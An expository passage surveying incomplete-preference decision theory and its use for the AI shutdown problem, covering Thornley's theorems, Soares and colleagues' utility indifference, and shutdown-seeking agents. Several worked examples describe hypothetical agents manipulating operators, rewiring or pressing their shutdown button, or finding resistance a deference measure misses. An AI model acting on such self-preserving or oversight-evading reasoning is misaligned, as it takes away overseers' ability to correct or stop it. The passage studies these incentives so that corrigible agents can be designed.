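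The agent can then rank two lotteries only if they give the same chance of an evening shutdown. If disabling the button would change that chance by one percentage point, the agent has a preferential gap between disabling it and leaving it alone, even if disabling it would take a lot of work. Its preferences neither favor interfering nor rule it out, so much depends on how the agent chooses when it has a gap.

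### Incomplete tastes and incomplete beliefs

In the multi-utility theorem, the agent knows the probabilities but has incomplete tastes. An agent could instead have complete tastes but be unable to settle on one probability for some event. The economist Truman Bewley modelled this case in 1986. Theorists call his model Knightian, after Frank Knight, who had distinguished risks with known probabilities from uncertainty without them. The agent has one utility function and a set of probability distributions, and it prefers one action to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) calls the two sources of incompleteness "indecisiveness in tastes" and "indecisiveness in beliefs".

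Either one can produce the same missing preference. For example, suppose two agents each look after a slow website. Each can restart the server, which is certain to help a little and has a utility of 4, or install an update that might fail, in which case it has a utility of 0.

- The first agent values a successful update at exactly 10, but its probabilities for success range from 30% to 60%.
- The second agent knows that the update has a 50% chance of working, but it values success at anywhere from 6 to 12.

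For both agents, the expected utility of the update ranges from 3 to 6. Neither agent ranks the update against the restart, and neither would do so even if the restart improved to 5. Someone who saw only these choices could not tell the agents apart.

A gamble with known odds would distinguish the two agents. Suppose each is offered a fair coin toss for the benefits of a successful update. The first agent values the toss at exactly 5 and prefers it to the restart, while the second values it at 3 to 6 and still has a gap between the two options. Developers would need to respond to the two agents' gaps differently. Running the update on a test server might close the first agent's gap, but it wouldn't close the second's, because that agent needs guidance about what the website's speed is worth. The difference also matters for shutdown, since a gap that rests on incomplete beliefs can close as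 soon as the agent learns more.

An agent's beliefs and tastes can also both be incomplete. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995), in *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*, represent this with a set of pairs, each with a probability distribution and a utility function. The agent prefers one option to another when that option has higher expected utility under every pair.

Pairing each adviser's probabilities with their values preserves information that two separate sets would lose. Suppose the website agent relies on two advisers. One gives the update a 60% chance of working and values success at 6, while the other gives it a 30% chance and values success at 12. Both calculate an expected utility of 3.6, so they and the agent prefer the restart. If developers stored the probabilities and values separately and allowed every combination, the update's expected utility would range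 from 1.8 to 7.2, and the agent would have a preferential gap even though both advisers prefer the restart. If developers instead averaged the probabilities and values separately, the update would have a 45% chance of a success worth 9, for an expected utility of 4.05, and the agent would install it against the advice of both.

*The shape of incomplete preferences* avoids the difficulty with averages by giving each combination of a circumstance and a consequence a single number, which reflects both how likely the circumstance is and how much the consequence is worth. Both advisers assign 3.6 to a successful update, so the average is also 3.6, and the agent restarts the server. But the likelihood and the value are then hard to separate. To recover separate probabilities and utilities, Seidenfeld and colleagues needed two further axioms about outcomes having the same worth in all circumstances,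 and even then they could establish the separation only for utilities that are "almost" independent of circumstances.

The merged form is convenient in machine learning. Benavoli and colleagues encode each action as a list of its consequences in every possible circumstance and learn its overall utility directly from people's choices, using a neural network or a similar model. Their method is more general because they don't assume that an outcome's worth is independent of circumstances. But developers can't tell from the learned utility alone whether to gather facts or ask about values.

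### Choice functions

All these representations compare two options at a time, but a choice function takes the whole set of available options and returns those the agent finds acceptable. It may return several without specifying how the agent picks among them.

One such function, maximality, accepts an option unless the agent prefers an available alternative to it. E-admissibility, a rule associated with the philosopher Isaac Levi, is stricter. It accepts an option only if that option is best, or tied for best, among those available according to at least one utility function or probability distribution in the agent's set. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues compare the two rules for sets of probabilities in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. Under both rules, the agent rejects an option if some alternative has a higher expected utility under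 every probability distribution in the set. Both reduce to ordinary expected utility maximization when the set contains only one probability distribution.

The rules come apart when the shop sells only pistachio, mint choc chip and vanilla. No flavour beats another on both functions, so maximality accepts all three. For E-admissibility, let the customer's set contain every average of the two functions, with weight *w* on *u*₁ and 1 − *w* on *u*₂. The scores are:

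- Pistachio: 8 − 6*w*
- Mint choc chip: 4 + 4*w*
- Vanilla: 5 − *w*

Vanilla beats pistachio only if *w* is above 0.6, and it beats mint choc chip only if *w* is below 0.2. No weight satisfies both conditions, so vanilla is never best and is not E-admissible. The same numbers can illustrate incomplete beliefs if the two columns are payoffs in two possible states of the world and *w* is the probability of the first state. Vanilla then doesn't have the highest expected payoff at any probability.

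Someone who favours maximality can reasonably ask which flavour the customer should have chosen over vanilla, since they prefer neither pistachio nor mint choc chip to it. One reply is that every way of settling the customer's conflict favours some other flavour over vanilla, though not always the same one. The dispute matters less if the customer can toss a coin between pistachio and mint choc chip. The toss beats vanilla on both functions, so maximality also rejects vanilla when the toss is an option. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) notes that the two rules agree when there are only two options or when the set of options is convex, as it is when the agent can choose any random mixture of them.

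The rules agree on every pair, so pairwise comparisons can't always determine what an E-admissible agent should accept from a larger menu. Suppose strawberry, which scores 6 on *u*₁ and 7 on *u*₂, replaces vanilla. If the customer's set contains only the two original functions, strawberry is never best, since *u*₁ puts mint choc chip first and *u*₂ puts pistachio first. If the set also contains their weighted averages, strawberry is best at *w* = 0.4, where it scores 6.6 and the others score 5.6. The customer's preferences between any two lotteries are the same with either set, but strawberry is acceptable only when the set includes the averages.

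*Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020) proves that, among choice functions that meet its general axioms, those that follow maximality are exactly the ones completely determined by choices between two options. Choice functions based on E-admissibility carry more information, since any two different sets of probabilities give different choice functions, as Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane show in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*.

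The strawberry case matters for an ensemble of reward models such as Wang's. An answer that every model ranks a close second may be the most sensible compromise, but it would fail a test that requires at least one model to rank it first. Developers who want to allow compromises should include the averages or use maximality. Evren similarly distinguishes two interpretations of a set of functions. The set can represent one agent's possible selves, each of which might guide a choice on its own, or a coalition whose members act only on what none of them opposes.

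Ties complicate the comparison. Suppose the shop adds a mint sorbet that scores 8 on *u*₁ and 3 on *u*₂. By the multi-utility formula, the customer prefers mint choc chip, which scores the same on *u*₁ and higher on *u*₂. The sorbet still ties for best under *u*₁, so it is E-admissible but not maximal. Evren avoids such cases by using a representation in which the agent prefers an option only when every function scores it strictly higher. Under this representation, if the set of functions is convex and compact, maximising each function in turn yields exactly the maximal lotteries in any convex set. Evren accepts that the customer then no longer prefers mint choc chip to the sorbet.

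### What each representation costs

Aumann's representation is the easiest to use, because an agent with one utility function can apply any ordinary method of optimisation. It is a poor choice for identifying where the agent's preferences are incomplete.

A preorder written out pair by pair records every gap, but the list can be long, since a hundred options make 4,950 pairs. When the options are possible histories of an agent's behaviour, there are too many to list. Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu (2024), in *Nash Equilibrium in Games on Graphs with Incomplete Preferences*, shorten the list for agents with goals such as visiting the kitchen and then the living room. They use a preference automaton, a machine with finitely many states that moves between them as events occur. Two histories that end in the same state count as equally good, so the preorder only has to compare states. They also give an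 algorithm that finds the equilibria, in time polynomial in the size of the game, when two players with partly aligned preferences ignore each other's interests.

Comparing two lotteries under a finite set of utility functions requires computing two expected values per function. An ensemble of reward models is such a set, so each additional model requires one more evaluation per answer. But the set may be infinite even when the number of outcomes is finite. Evren compares finding the maximal lotteries in such cases to finding the efficient arrangements for a society of infinitely many people. The ranges of weights in the reward-model example avoid this problem because checking their endpoints is enough to decide every comparison.

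To identify the E-admissible options, *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) suggests finding the maximal options first and then solving a linear program for each, which means searching for numbers that satisfy a set of linear conditions. For vanilla, the program looks for a weight *w* between 0 and 1 with 5 − *w* ≥ 8 − 6*w* and 5 − *w* ≥ 4 + 4*w*, and finds none. Computers solve linear programs quickly, so this method is practical when someone can list the options and score them.

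Learning a choice function is harder, because the data may have to cover whole menus. Ten options make 45 pairs but 1,013 menus of two or more. *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues, 2022) reduces the data needed by working from a finite list of options that a person definitely rejects from particular menus. Its algorithm finds the most cautious E-admissible choice function that fits the list, also by solving linear problems. Earlier methods could mostly use only pairwise comparisons.

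A language model has too many possible answers to list, so it would have to apply these rules to a small sample, and the results would depend on which answers were in it. If the sample contains only vanilla and pistachio, vanilla passes both tests, but adding mint choc chip makes vanilla fail E-admissibility.

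## How an agent can choose between incomparable options

When a shop sells pistachio, mint and mint choc chip, maximality rules out plain mint, because the customer prefers mint choc chip to it. Maximality permits either of the other two flavours, but the customer still has to order one. A preferential gap doesn't determine what an agent does, so its designers have to add a rule that does. That rule affects how useful the agent is and how much control people keep over it.

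### What maximality permits

An agent can almost always follow maximality, because at least one option is maximal as long as the number of options is finite and the agent's preferences don't run in a circle. A stricter rule would require the agent to choose an option that it ranks at least as high as every alternative, but if a customer has a gap between pistachio and mint, neither flavour qualifies. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, credit the economist Amartya Sen with distinguishing the two rules.

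The rule can leave an agent worse off when the agent applies it to one choice at a time. Bales and colleagues describe a series of trades in which our customer swaps pistachio for mint, pays an extra ten cents to swap mint for mint choc chip, and then swaps back to pistachio. Maximality permits every step, yet the customer ends up with the original flavour and ten cents less. Whether an agent makes all these trades depends on how it plans ahead.

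Maximality also does not determine which permitted option the agent will take. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* distinguishes between the choices an agent's preferences permit, the choices they require, and the choices the agent actually makes. In *Pick the sugar*, Bradley concludes from a puzzle about scuba and safari holidays that preference and rational permission are less simply related than theorists usually assume. The agent's actual choices matter most for shutdown. An agent with a preferential gap between an early and a late shutdown could choose the late one every time without violating maximality.

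### Tossing a coin or staying put

An agent could choose at random among its maximal options. Wang points out that this is fast, takes few resources and is perhaps fairer. The agent also loses nothing by its own standards, since it doesn't prefer any other option to the one it gets.

Random choice works badly if the agent repeats it in the middle of a task. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* describes a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away. If the mule picks one at random and keeps walking, it arrives after five one-metre steps. If the hay and water are in opposite directions and the mule tosses a coin before every step, it needs 25 steps on average. An agent therefore does better to pick a whole plan at random and stick to it. Once the mule has set off, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't mean it preferred that option all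 along.

An agent can also keep the status quo unless it prefers something else. Economists often call this inertia and associate it with Bewley, whose model of incomplete beliefs appeared above. *Why Not Subagents?* describes a version in which an agent contains several subagents with different tastes in pizza and accepts a new topping only if they all prefer it to the current one. An ice cream customer who followed this rule would never lose ten cents in the series of trades above, because they would refuse to swap pistachio for mint. But the flavour they ended up with would depend on the one they started with.

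Thornley objects that some choices have no obvious status quo. A customer who has just walked into the shop isn't holding any ice cream. Even if we count having none as the status quo, the customer prefers both pistachio and mint to that, so the rule doesn't decide between them.

Shutdown raises a further difficulty because people can describe the status quo in more than one way. When an operator reaches for the button, the status quo could be that the agent is running or that the button works. The first description favours protecting the agent's operation, and the second favours leaving the button alone. Designers who relied on inertia would have to specify the right description and make sure the agent kept to it.

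### What choices reveal about preferences

Thornley defines preferences by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it chooses that option deterministically, and it lacks a preference between them if it chooses stochastically, so that each has some chance of being picked. Thornley uses "preference" as a technical term and doesn't claim that preferences in the ordinary sense are just behaviour.

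Other philosophers treat a lack of preference as a state of mind. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, says it can amount to "tortured ambivalence", and Doody, in *Hard Choices Made Harder*, describes ambivalence as a psychological state that belongs with desires rather than beliefs. On this view, a customer could be torn between pistachio and mint and still order pistachio every time out of habit. Under Thornley's definition, this customer prefers pistachio.

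An observer can infer little about an agent's state of mind from random choice, which could come from indifference, a gap, uncertainty or simple mistakes. An agent that always picks the first item on a list also looks random to an observer who shuffles the list. The small-improvement test can rule out indifference, but the customer must choose repeatedly within each of three pairs: pistachio and mint, pistachio and mint choc chip, and mint choc chip and mint. If their choices vary in the first two pairs but never in the third, they have a gap by Thornley's definition. But someone who has complete preferences and doesn't know their own tastes could produce the same pattern by guessing afresh each time which flavour they would enjoy more.

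Consistent choices are also hard to interpret, because no number of them proves that an agent chooses deterministically. An agent that picks one option 99% of the time has an 82% chance of picking it in all of 20 trials. A single exception would be enough to show that its choices weren't deterministic.

The definition also makes an agent's preferences depend on settings we wouldn't ordinarily consider part of its values. A language model usually samples each word from a range of likely ones, and developers can adjust how random the sampling is. If they set the model to always pick the most likely word, it would in principle give the same answer whenever it faced the same choice in the same words. It would then have few or no gaps, even though its training hadn't changed.

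These grounds don't justify rejecting the definition, because it is meant only to describe what a machine will do. But it guarantees less than it may seem to, since an agent that chose the late shutdown 99 times out of 100 would still count as having no preference.

### Asking a person or forming a new preference

An agent that recognises a hard choice could also refer it to a person. The philosopher Ruth Chang, whom Wang quotes, favours this approach, writing that in hard choices "a machine should halt its processing and await human input". Such an agent would act on its preferences where it had them and leave the remaining trade-offs to people. However, the agent may not have time to ask. Wang argued this about self-driving cars, and he thinks the same is probably true of algorithmic trading and military uses.

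Deferring to a person is safe only if the agent has something safe to do while it waits. If an agent that manages a power grid stops to ask which district should lose electricity, one district may lose it before anyone answers. Designers must decide what the agent does in the meantime, much as they must define the status quo for an agent that follows inertia. The person it asks may also find the options incomparable.

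Chang thinks people can resolve such choices without new information. The Uehiro Centre's *Nudges and Incomplete Preferences* (2022) recounts her best-known example, a choice between becoming a philosopher and becoming a lawyer. Each career is better in some respects, and the chooser has no settled rate for trading these respects off. Chang says the careers are "on a par", a fourth way for options to compare besides better, worse and equal. In her view, the reasons the chooser already has don't settle the choice, but the chooser can create a new reason for one career by committing to it, and so become someone for whom that career is the better choice.

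A coin toss would skip this step. According to Wang, Chang thinks there is always something wrong with settling a hard choice that way. Wang disagrees about minor choices. He would happily toss a coin to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona, but he thinks it would be inappropriate for Sartre's student to decide by coin toss.

Wang agrees with Chang that people can often form a preference by deliberating. His Resolution Problem is that current AI agents apparently can't. To resolve a hard choice in his sense, an agent has to form a preference it lacked, through deliberation that changes the agent itself. An agent could easily get an answer by tossing a coin or switching to a single weighted sum, but neither would count as resolving the choice. Its objectives left the options unranked, so it could resolve the choice only by changing them. People do something like this when they reconsider their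 goals or moderate their desires.

Some AI systems can already modify their own reward models to a limited extent. Wang replies that people design the higher-level procedures that govern these changes for their own purposes. He offers no proof that machines can't do more and says he is relying on expert opinion. He also seems to contrast machines with people too sharply, since we didn't choose the capacities we deliberate with either. An agent with a lasting memory could reason about two cities, record that it will favour the cheaper one, and follow that note from then on. Wang might deny that the agent had remade itself, but its behaviour could look much like commitment.

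Wang doesn't decide whether developers should try to build agents that resolve hard choices. One possible benefit is accountability. When an agent chooses at random, its internal state only partly determines what it does, so if we ever want to hold AI agents responsible for hard choices, they may have to resolve those choices rather than choose at random. But an agent that can change its objectives may adopt harmful ones, and people may find its objectives harder to track. Wang also suggests that people may want to make some trade-offs themselves, however capable machines become.

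The gain in competence seems small. If the agent has no preference between two options, resolving the choice can't get it anything it previously ranked above the result of a coin toss. Resolution would make its behaviour more consistent, but so would sticking to a plan chosen at random. The loss of control could be much larger, especially if safety depends on a gap. An agent that could resolve any gap by deliberating might resolve one about its own shutdown and conclude that it would rather keep running.

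### When the agent doesn't know which outcome it will get

So far the agent has known what each option would give it. Usually, though, an agent chooses between actions whose results are uncertain. Even a complete list of its preferences and preferential gaps between results may not determine how it should rank those actions. Hare showed this with a puzzle called opaque sweetening.

In Doody's version, someone tosses a coin to decide which of two boxes gets a voucher for a ski trip and which gets a voucher for a beach holiday. The agent can't see inside the boxes. It has a preferential gap between the two holidays, so adding a small amount of money to either one wouldn't make the agent prefer it. Someone then adds money to the right-hand box, a dollar in Hare's original case.

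| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Right box** | Ski trip + $1 | Beach holiday + $1 |
| **Left box** | Beach holiday | Ski trip |

The case for taking the right box is that it offers the same chances of the same holidays, plus a dollar. Hare also argues that the dollar gives the agent a reason to take the right box, while the agent has no reason to take the left one. His rule, which he calls prospectism, permits an action only if it has the highest expected utility under some way of filling in the gaps in the agent's preferences. The right box has the higher expected utility under every way of filling them in, so the agent must take it. An agent that satisfies the multi-utility theorem would also take the right box, because it ranks lotteries by the chances of each outcome, regardless of which coin result produces which outcome.

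The opposing argument is based on what the agent would prefer under each result of the coin toss. If the coin landed heads, the agent is comparing a ski trip plus a dollar with a beach holiday, and it has no preference. If it landed tails, the agent has no preference either. The agent knows that it would have no preference if it looked inside the boxes, so it is hard to see why it must have one before looking. Bales and colleagues therefore defend a principle they call Competitiveness, which permits an action if its outcome is no worse than the alternatives' outcomes in every possible state of the world.

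In *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, Schoenfield (2014) defends a similar principle. She argues that expected value is supposed to help us obtain what is valuable, so it shouldn't require a choice that we know won't achieve anything better. In her example, a donor can't rank a meal programme against an arts programme and has forgotten which office is to the east and which to the west. A traveller with a heavy suitcase could use a lift east. Schoenfield thinks the donor may still drive west.

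Doody shows exactly where the two sides conflict by adding a third option, the right box without its dollar. Four plausible principles then contradict one another:

1. If two options give the same chances of the same outcomes, the agent must be indifferent between them. So it is indifferent between the left box and the right box without the dollar.
2. If one option gives a preferred outcome in every case, the agent must prefer it. So it prefers the right box with the dollar to the right box without it.
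3. If the agent prefers one option to a second and is indifferent between the second and a third, it must prefer the first to the third. So it prefers the right box with the dollar to the left box.
4. If an option never gives a worse outcome than another, the agent isn't required to prefer the other. So it isn't required to prefer the right box.

Most of the debate is over the first and fourth principles. Bales and colleagues challenge Hare's argument about reasons with a case in which someone chooses between two boxes. Each box gives an even chance of a voucher for a suit shop or a casual clothes shop, and an even chance of a suit. One box also contains a dollar. In the other, the suit comes with the casual voucher, a combination that the person values far above anything else on offer. The extra dollar is therefore a poor reason to choose the box that contains it. The case shows that we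 can't always judge an outcome by listing its parts, but it doesn't affect the argument from equal chances, because here the boxes don't offer the same combinations.

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, reply in defense of taking the dollar. They first argue that we shouldn't always adopt the attitudes we would have with full information. Suppose one ticket pays a dollar on heads and another pays a dollar on tails. We know we will prefer one of them once we see how the coin lands, but we should be indifferent beforehand.

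They then argue for indifference between the boxes without the dollar, starting from outcomes that are easy to compare. Anyone would rather eat an apple or an orange than poison. It seems reasonable not to care whether a fair coin gives us the apple on heads and the poison on tails or the reverse, and likewise for the orange and the poison. Now consider four gambles over three equally likely states:

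| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gamble 1** | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| **Gamble 2** | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| **Gamble 3** | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| **Gamble 4** | Orange | Apple | Poison |

Each gamble is the same as the one above it, except that the poison and a piece of fruit have swapped places. If we ignore the state in which nothing changes, we should be indifferent between each gamble and the next, and so, by transitivity, between the first and the last. The only difference between those two is that the apple and the orange have swapped places. So we should be indifferent to which state gives us which fruit, even if we can't compare apples and oranges. The same reasoning applies to the holidays, so we should choose the option with the dollar.

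This seems the best argument on either side, because it assumes indifference to such swaps only between comparable outcomes. A defender of the fourth principle can resist it only by rejecting that assumption, giving up transitivity, or denying that we may ignore states in which two gambles have the same outcome. *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) also concludes that the agent should take the dollar.

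But the conclusion depends on the odds. Suppose a utility function values the ski trip at *d* more than the beach holiday and the dollar at *s*, and the right box contains the ski trip with probability *p*. The expected utility of the right box exceeds that of the left by *s* + (2*p* − 1)*d*. At even odds *d* drops out, so the right box has the higher expected utility on every function. Bales and colleagues consider a version in which the right box contains the ski trip only if a die lands on six. The difference is then *s* − (2/3)*d*, so the left box has the higher expected utility on any function with *d* greater than 1.5*s*. The left box now offers a much better chance of skiing, which is a good reason to consider it, though Bales and colleagues find it odd that Hare's rule no longer requires choosing the box with the dollar.

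An agent with a gap about shutdown could face the same puzzle. Suppose there is an even chance that an operator will press the shutdown button at noon. Normally, the agent shuts down at noon if the operator presses the button and in the evening otherwise. The agent could rewire the button to reverse these outcomes, which would also let it do slightly better work whenever it shuts down. The chances of each shutdown time are the same either way, so an agent that considers only the chances must prefer to rewire the button. An agent that follows the opposing view may lack a preference, because whatever the operator does, it is comparing a noon shutdown with an evening one. But by Thornley's definition, an agent that lacks a preference would still sometimes rewire the button.

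## Why agents with complete preferences tend to interfere with shutdown

An agent with complete preferences can rank any two outcomes, including being shut down and continuing to run. Unless it ranks these equally, it has a reason to influence whether people press its shutdown button. Soares and colleagues proved a result of this kind for agents that maximise a single utility function, and Thornley extended it to a wider class of agents. These theorems are the main argument for giving an agent preferential gaps, because they assume complete preferences, and Thornley hopes developers can drop that assumption.

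### Setting the payoff for shutting down

In Soares and colleagues' model, the agent acts once, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. If they leave it alone, the agent gets utility from its ordinary work. If they press it, the agent gets a fixed utility for shutting down and a lower one for carrying on. The agent therefore shuts down once they press the button, however large or small that fixed utility is. The size matters earlier, while the agent can still influence whether the programmers press the button.

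Suppose the agent's work is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. The agent could talk them out of it, which lowers the chance to 10%, or provoke them, which raises it to 90%. Either would take enough effort to reduce the value of its work to 9. If *c* is the payoff for shutting down, the agent's expected utilities are:

- Leave them alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5*c* = 5 + 0.5*c*
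- Talk them out of it: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1*c* = 8.1 + 0.1*c*
- Provoke them: 0.1 × 9 + 0.9*c* = 0.9 + 0.9*c*

The agent talks the programmers out of pressing the button if *c* is below 7.75, provokes them into pressing it if *c* is above 10.25, and leaves them alone in between. If influencing them reduced the agent's payoff by 0.1 instead of 1, the safe range would shrink to between 9.775 and 10.025. As that reduction approaches zero, the safe range narrows to 10, the value of the work.

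An agent that is neutral about shutdown can also lose that neutrality when its circumstances change. Soares and colleagues point out that such an agent might win the lottery, which would give it more to gain from staying on and so a reason to prevent shutdown. If its prospects got worse instead, it would have a reason to seek shutdown.

Goldstein (2024) does not regard too high a payoff for shutdown as a failure, and argues in *Shutdown-seeking AI* for building agents that want to shut down. If such an agent worked out how to escape human control, it would shut itself down instead of doing harm. Goldstein also thinks that its incentive to manipulate people into shutting it down is less serious than Soares and colleagues feared. Thornley objects that an agent with this incentive is less useful.

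### Correcting the payoff automatically

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. The threat would not be enough to control a highly capable AI, which could try to take over the explosives, the detonator or the person. He therefore looked for a way to make the AI indifferent to whether the explosives went off.

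Soares and colleagues built a version of this idea into their model by adding a correcting term to the payoff for shutting down:

*f*(*a*) = E[*U*ₙ | no press, *a*] − E[*U*ₛ | press, *a*]

Here *a* is the agent's first action, *U*ₙ is its utility from ordinary work, and *U*ₛ is its utility from shutting down properly. The term adds the utility the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, and subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. Its expected utility is then the same whether or not the programmers press the button. In the example, leaving them alone has an expected utility of 10 in both cases, and influencing them has an expected utility of 9. The agent therefore leaves them alone, and it would do so however slightly influencing them lowered its expected utility.

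But an agent with this correction chooses its first action as if it were certain that nobody would press the button, which causes two new problems. The first is that it won't give up any utility to keep its shutdown mechanism working. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. It could write the software so that the machinery comes to a safe halt when someone presses the button, but it won't if this takes even slightly more effort. Runaway machinery would lower the agent's utility from shutting down, but the correcting term would make up for the loss.

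The other problem is that the agent may press the button itself to avoid bad news. Suppose it gets a utility of 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so just watching the coin has an expected utility of 5. If the agent builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, and the agent's expected utility given no press is 10. The correcting term makes a press worth 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach its button might instead commit to causing damage whenever it had bad luck, so that people would press the button for it.

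Soares and colleagues think that a different way of reasoning about what would have happened if the button had not been pressed might solve the coin problem. The machinery problem looks harder, because the method keeps the agent neutral by compensating it for whatever it loses when it shuts down.

### From a preference to interference

Thornley's three theorems do not require the agent to maximise expected utility. He considers an agent that can try to prevent people from pressing the button, which lowers the chance of a press, try to cause them to press it, which raises the chance, or leave the button alone. The table lists his assumptions about the agent in each theorem.

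| Assumption | What it means | Theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | The agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is on offer | All three |
| Transitivity | If it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z | All three |
| Backward Induction | It predicts what it would choose or get at the next step, and judges its present actions accordingly | First |
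| Better Chances | It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y | First |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | It doesn't care about moving probability between prospects it is indifferent between | First |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | It doesn't care, in itself, whether it tried to manipulate the button | First |
| Completeness | It has no preferential gaps | Second and Third |
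| Pareto Indifference | It is indifferent between trajectories with the same utility at every step and the same shutdown time | Third |

By the First Theorem, an agent that prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers the outcome in which someone presses the button will reliably try to cause one.

Suppose the chance that the shutdown button is pressed is 10% if the agent tries to prevent it, 50% if the agent leaves the button alone, and 90% if the agent tries to cause it. In this theorem, manipulating the button changes only these chances, and the agent doesn't mind manipulating it. Each action is therefore a gamble between staying on and shutting down. An agent that prefers to stay on has a 90% chance of doing so if it tries to prevent a press, compared with 50% if it leaves the button alone and 10% if it tries to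 cause a press. By Better Chances, it prefers trying to prevent a press to both alternatives. By the same reasoning, an agent that prefers to shut down prefers trying to cause a press.

This theorem doesn't require complete preferences. Better Chances also holds in reverse, so an agent with no preference between staying on and shutting down has no preference among the three actions either. The remaining question is how often a useful agent will have a preference between staying on and shutting down.

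### Why useful agents have such preferences

Thornley's Second Theorem depends on completeness. A simple version has one short trajectory and two long ones. A useful agent must prefer some trajectories to others of the same length, so suppose it prefers the long trajectory in which it makes $2 to the long one in which it makes $1. If it lacks a preference between the short trajectory and making $1, completeness implies that it is indifferent between them, so it must prefer making $2 to the short trajectory. If it is instead indifferent between the short trajectory and making $2, it must prefer the short trajectory to making $1. Either way, it has a preference about when it shuts down.

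The more finely an agent distinguishes between outcomes, the more preferences it has between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley imagines an agent that can discover between zero and five facts in either a short or a long trajectory, and that prefers more facts to fewer within each length. There are 36 ways to pair a short trajectory with a long one. Each short trajectory can be exactly as good as at most one long one, so the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 pairs and must have one in at least 30. With a hundred possible numbers of facts instead of six, it could lack a preference in at most 1% of pairs.

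Completeness is the assumption that lets us infer "is indifferent" from "lacks a preference". An agent with incomplete preferences could prefer more facts to fewer within each length and still lack a preference in all 36 pairs. If the agent's preferences are complete, what we want from it is what Thornley later called a "knife edge".

### How patience raises the price

Interfering with a shutdown button usually takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its goals. Thornley's Third Theorem gives a reason to doubt that this will be enough to deter the agent. An agent is patient to the extent that it will accept less now for more later, and most useful work requires such patience. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up to influence a later shutdown.

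The fact-finding agent shows how this works. Suppose it would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, which is not a demanding standard of patience. Suppose also that, if it finds no facts tomorrow, it doesn't care whether it runs that day or has already shut down. Three comparisons then follow:

1. The agent prefers finding nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow to finding 50 today and nothing tomorrow.
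2. It is indifferent between finding 50 today and nothing tomorrow, and finding 50 today and shutting down before tomorrow's work.
3. So it prefers finding nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow to finding 50 today and then shutting down.

The agent would therefore give up all 50 of today's facts to prevent the shutdown. An agent that valued facts equally no matter when it found them would give up as many as 100.

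In the general proof, completeness ensures that there is always some comparison of this kind to work with. Take a trajectory that continues and another that is the same until it stops early. A patient agent prefers a version of the longer trajectory in which it sacrifices something now for a larger gain later. It also ranks the longer trajectory above a version in which it takes a gain now and loses more later. With complete preferences, there are only three possibilities:

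- If the agent prefers the longer trajectory to the shorter one, it will make the sacrifice to prevent shutdown.
- If it prefers the shorter one, it will give up the immediate gain to cause shutdown.
- If it is indifferent, it will do either, depending on which is available.

None of this follows if the agent has a preferential gap between the two trajectories, because it can then prefer the improved long trajectory to the original long one without preferring it to the short one.

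Developers could instead make the agent impatient, for example by giving it less reward for facts it finds later. Thornley considers this promising but limited. An agent with no patience would be nearly useless, and one with a little patience would still give up something to interfere. The approach works only if people can ensure that interfering always requires the agent to give up more than it is willing to.

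### Whether ordinary gaps are enough

Thornley's theorems show that we can be sure an agent won't manipulate the shutdown button only if it violates at least one of his assumptions. But violating one isn't always enough. An agent that weighs several criteria can have gaps in its preferences, which violates completeness, and still resist shutdown.

The following example is new. An agent has been ordered to stop, and it judges its options by how well they serve its task and how much they defer to people. Complying scores 0 on the task and 1 on deference. Resisting scores *g* on the task and 0 on deference, where *g* is what the agent would gain by finishing its work. The weight *w* on the task can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, and the agent prefers one option to another only if it scores higher at every weight in that range.

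Complying scores 1 − *w* in total, and resisting scores *gw*. At a task weight *w* of 0.9, resisting scores higher if *g* is above 1/9. At a weight of 0.1, it scores higher only if *g* is above 9. The agent therefore prefers to comply when *g* is below 1/9 and to resist when *g* is above 9. Between those values, it has a preferential gap. The table compares this agent with two agents whose weights are fixed.

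| Gain from resisting | Task weight 0.1 | Task weight 0.5 | Any weight from 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/9 | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| Between 1/9 and 1 | Complies | Complies | May do either |
| Between 1 and 9 | Complies | Resists | May do either |
| Above 9 | Resists | Resists | Resists |

The gap permits the agent to resist at middling stakes and doesn't prevent it from resisting at high ones. The agent is no safer than one with complete preferences and a task weight fixed at 0.1, which reliably complies until *g* reaches 9. In this example, an agent defers to people only if it gives deference enough weight, not because it lacks some preferences.

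A wider range of weights moves the limits without removing them. With weights from 0.01 to 0.99, the gap extends from 1/99 to 99. If the range includes a task weight of zero, no gain can make the agent prefer to resist, as long as complying scores higher on deference. But if the agent finds a form of resistance that its measure of deference doesn't detect, resisting scores (*g*, 1), and the agent prefers it for any gain.

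All these gaps are local, like the ice cream customer's, because a large enough change to the options closes them. Thornley takes the distinction between local and global gaps from the philosopher Ralf Bader, and wants the gaps between shutdown times to be global. In the example, a global gap would have to remain under every value of *g* and every change to the deference scores.

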